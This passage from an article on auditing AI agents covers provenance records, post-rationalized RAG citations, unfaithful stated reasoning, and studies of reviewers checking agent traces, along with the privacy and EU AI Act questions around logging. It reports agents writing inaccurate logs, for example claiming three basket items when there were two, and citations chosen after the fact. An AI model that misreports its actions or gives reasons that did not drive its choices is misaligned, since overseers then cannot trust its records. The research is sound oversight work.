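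The published model has no class for a mention or a rejected candidate. For an email to Alex, a PROV-AGENT graph would answer the four questions unevenly:

| Question | Where the answer would be |
|---|---|
| Which entity? | In the stored inputs of the email tool |
| Which words? | In the prompt, with no link from "Alex" to an identifier |
| Which other candidates? | In the stored output of the lookup, if it returned them |
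| What decided? | Perhaps in the model's response, in the model's own words |

A developer could add the missing links, since PROV allows extensions. But the graph would lack any candidate that the lookup never returned. For the first log, it would contain a complete and accurate record of the wrong cancellation without showing that there was another customer.

It can be unclear even who acted. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook whose audit trail recorded 7,710 writes over seven months of 2026. An autonomous agent and a second program shared one account, so the account name alone can't show which of them made a change.

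Raw logs also get long, and Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that seeing every event doesn't make a run auditable, because the reviewer still has to work out which events matter. Their system draws a graph that links each of an agent's conclusions to the files, actions and checks behind it. Ordinary software copies the original records, but a language model groups them and draws the links. Because these links are an interpretation and could be wrong, the system keeps a path from each one back to the source.

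*ProReviewer* (2026) suggests that this precaution is worthwhile. It describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence. Two people compared 172 log entries with the source papers. More of the failures arose when the agent extracted or interpreted evidence than when it based its review on the log. One type of error was reading a number from the wrong row of a table, which confuses one item with another. Similarly, an agent summarising a customer's record may describe the neighbouring record by mistake, and only the stored original would reveal the error.

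### Reasons that arrive after the choice

A record can also list good evidence that had no influence on the choice. Citations are the best-studied case. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to write it. A model may draw on its training data to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever document agrees, which they call post-rationalization. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the answer had come from the document.

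A model can cite a passage that played no part in its answer, because the answer is already in its input when it writes the citation and any passage that resembles the answer will look plausible. Some systems do this by design, writing an answer first and then searching for sources to attach. Similarly, an agent that fills in a recipient and then a "reason" field can produce a reason to fit the recipient it has already chosen. Putting the reason first doesn't guarantee that it is genuine, since the model may already favour one candidate internally.

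To test for this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, answer questions from five documents. They copied a few words from an answer into a document that the model had not cited for it, then asked again. A stray phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not a good reason to cite a document. Among the answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was one of the relevant documents the model had not cited before, and 12% of the time when it came from elsewhere.

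In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with a run without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The citation switched like this for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly did no better, which makes sense because their training rewarded the answer, not the citation.

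When the researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage somewhere 79% to 90% of the time. In comparison runs without the added words, the figure was 100%, so the high rate does not by itself indicate severe post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading of their main result. Because the altered passage contains the added words, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The tests show that citations are easy to move, but the share of citations that are unfaithful in normal use is still uncertain, particularly for current models.

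Research on model internals suggests why names may be a weak point. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B about the capital of Uganda with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied activations between the two runs. Changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. They conclude that whether the model cites the document depends heavily on whether a name in the question also appears in it. The activations at the answer itself mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected.

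If other models use the same shortcut, they would easily cite a page about the wrong Judge Day, because it contains the name in the question. Nobody seems to have tested this with shared names, though the experiment would be simple.

An agent's stated reasoning may also omit the real reason for its choice. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. An agent might therefore choose Alex Chen because Chen was first in the list, but write that it chose Chen for being on the launch team.

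How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A reviewer checking whether one email went to the right person only needs to know whether the available evidence singled that person out. Lin and colleagues evaluate only this question, and state that neither the evidence an agent saw nor its actions reveal what the model relied on. The real cause of the agent's choice matters more when the reviewer is deciding whether to trust it with the next thousand emails. If an agent always picks the first name and then finds a reason for it, its records will look excellent as long as the first name is right.

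A developer can test whether the stated reason decided the agent's choice by changing the task and replaying each version several times. If the agent switches to Alex Kumar when the developer lists Kumar first, the stated reason did not decide the choice. If the agent still picks Chen after the developer removes Chen from the launch team, the reason was at least unnecessary.

### Do reviewers catch more errors?

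Babu and Indukuri suggest that provenance records support auditing, but they didn't give the records to reviewers. A search found no study that measures whether people catch more actions on the wrong entity when they have such records. Studies of related tasks are only partly encouraging.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), one of these studies, describes a system that does scientific research and saves a structured trace of its work. The researchers took 50 claims from its results and 50 from each of two rival systems, and had AI auditors rather than people use the traces to identify the false ones.

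The auditors did worse on the rival systems' traces than on DiscoveryAgent's. The structure of the traces may not explain the whole gap, because DiscoveryAgent's claims went to its own audit agent and the others went to a coding agent. In one case, the auditors missed an error because the evidence in the trace was scattered across separate experiments instead of linked in one record. This supports storing the mention, the candidates and the deciding fact together, even if the log already contains each of them.

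Better records help human reviewers less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. Six times it estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held two. An agent's log can be wrong about what happened, so a reviewer also needs to see the state of the basket or of the customer's account.

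The third study compared the agent's ordinary trace with an improved display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to evidence. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were incorrect.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
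| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to it, because they appeared whenever the agent reported success in its trace. A provenance record with an "evidence" field could reassure reviewers in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

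Participants in these studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The steps in the first-match log are reasonable too. Several participants also wanted to see the options the agent had not taken. One complained that with citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". This is a good reason to record rejected candidates, although the study didn't test whether seeing them would improve accuracy.

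*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found the same overconfidence in a larger experiment, in which 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. A change to the wrong customer's account is this kind of defect. Checking that the cancellation succeeded wouldn't reveal it, but checking how many customers matched could.

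The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI assistant to help people verify facts. Showing people only the evidence the assistant had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the assistant's judgement was right. Where its judgement was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Other forms of help led people to rely on the assistant too much. For wrong-entity audits, this suggests showing reviewers the request and all the candidates before the agent's choice and reason.

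A direct test would take fairly little effort. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a protocol that gives each participant 15 minutes to audit a saved run containing a planted fault and balances different versions of the record across participants. To adapt it to this question, researchers could plant wrong-entity actions instead. One group could see the ordinary log, a second the evidence for the chosen entity, and a third the rejected candidates as well. Half of the runs should contain no error, because otherwise a record that made reviewers suspicious of everything would seem to improve auditing.

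### The privacy cost of rejected candidates

Answering the third audit question requires information about people who have nothing to do with the request. In the full-list log, the agent copied the street and latest order of the customer with account C-117, who never contacted the shop. If "Alex" matches 40 people in a company's directory, storing every match in full would add 39 irrelevant personal records to the log for a single email. More people may have access to the log than to the original database, and the log may be kept after the original records are deleted.

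Zhao and colleagues measured leaks in which agents repeated a namesake's details to the user. A stored log poses a different risk because it keeps those details even when the agent never repeats them.

Fortunately, a reviewer rarely needs the full records. There are cheaper ways to answer the third question:

| What the log stores | What a reviewer can find out | Cost to the other candidates |
|---|---|---|
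| The number of matches | That the request was ambiguous | Very low |
| Their identifiers and record versions | Who they were, with access to the database | Low, if the log restricts access |
| Only the fields that differed | Whether the evidence separated them | Moderate |
| Their full records | Everything the agent could see | High |

For most actions, storing identifiers and version numbers seems the best compromise. An authorised reviewer can then reconstruct the choice without spreading copies of people's addresses. But the database has to keep old versions, or a later change of address will erase the evidence. For an irreversible action such as a deletion, storing the differing fields for a limited time is easier to justify. The street check needs the least stored data, because a count and the user's answer are enough to explain the result.

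The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, which counts against storing 39 full records in case someone asks about an email. But the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, says otherwise. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so these duties would usually not apply to an agent that cancels shop orders.

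The Act doesn't generally require logs to list the candidates a system rejected. Its most detailed logging rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. This information answers much of the first two audit questions, but a log could meet the rule without showing that a second person matched almost as well.

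The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including logging. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies should check the amended text in force before relying on these dates.
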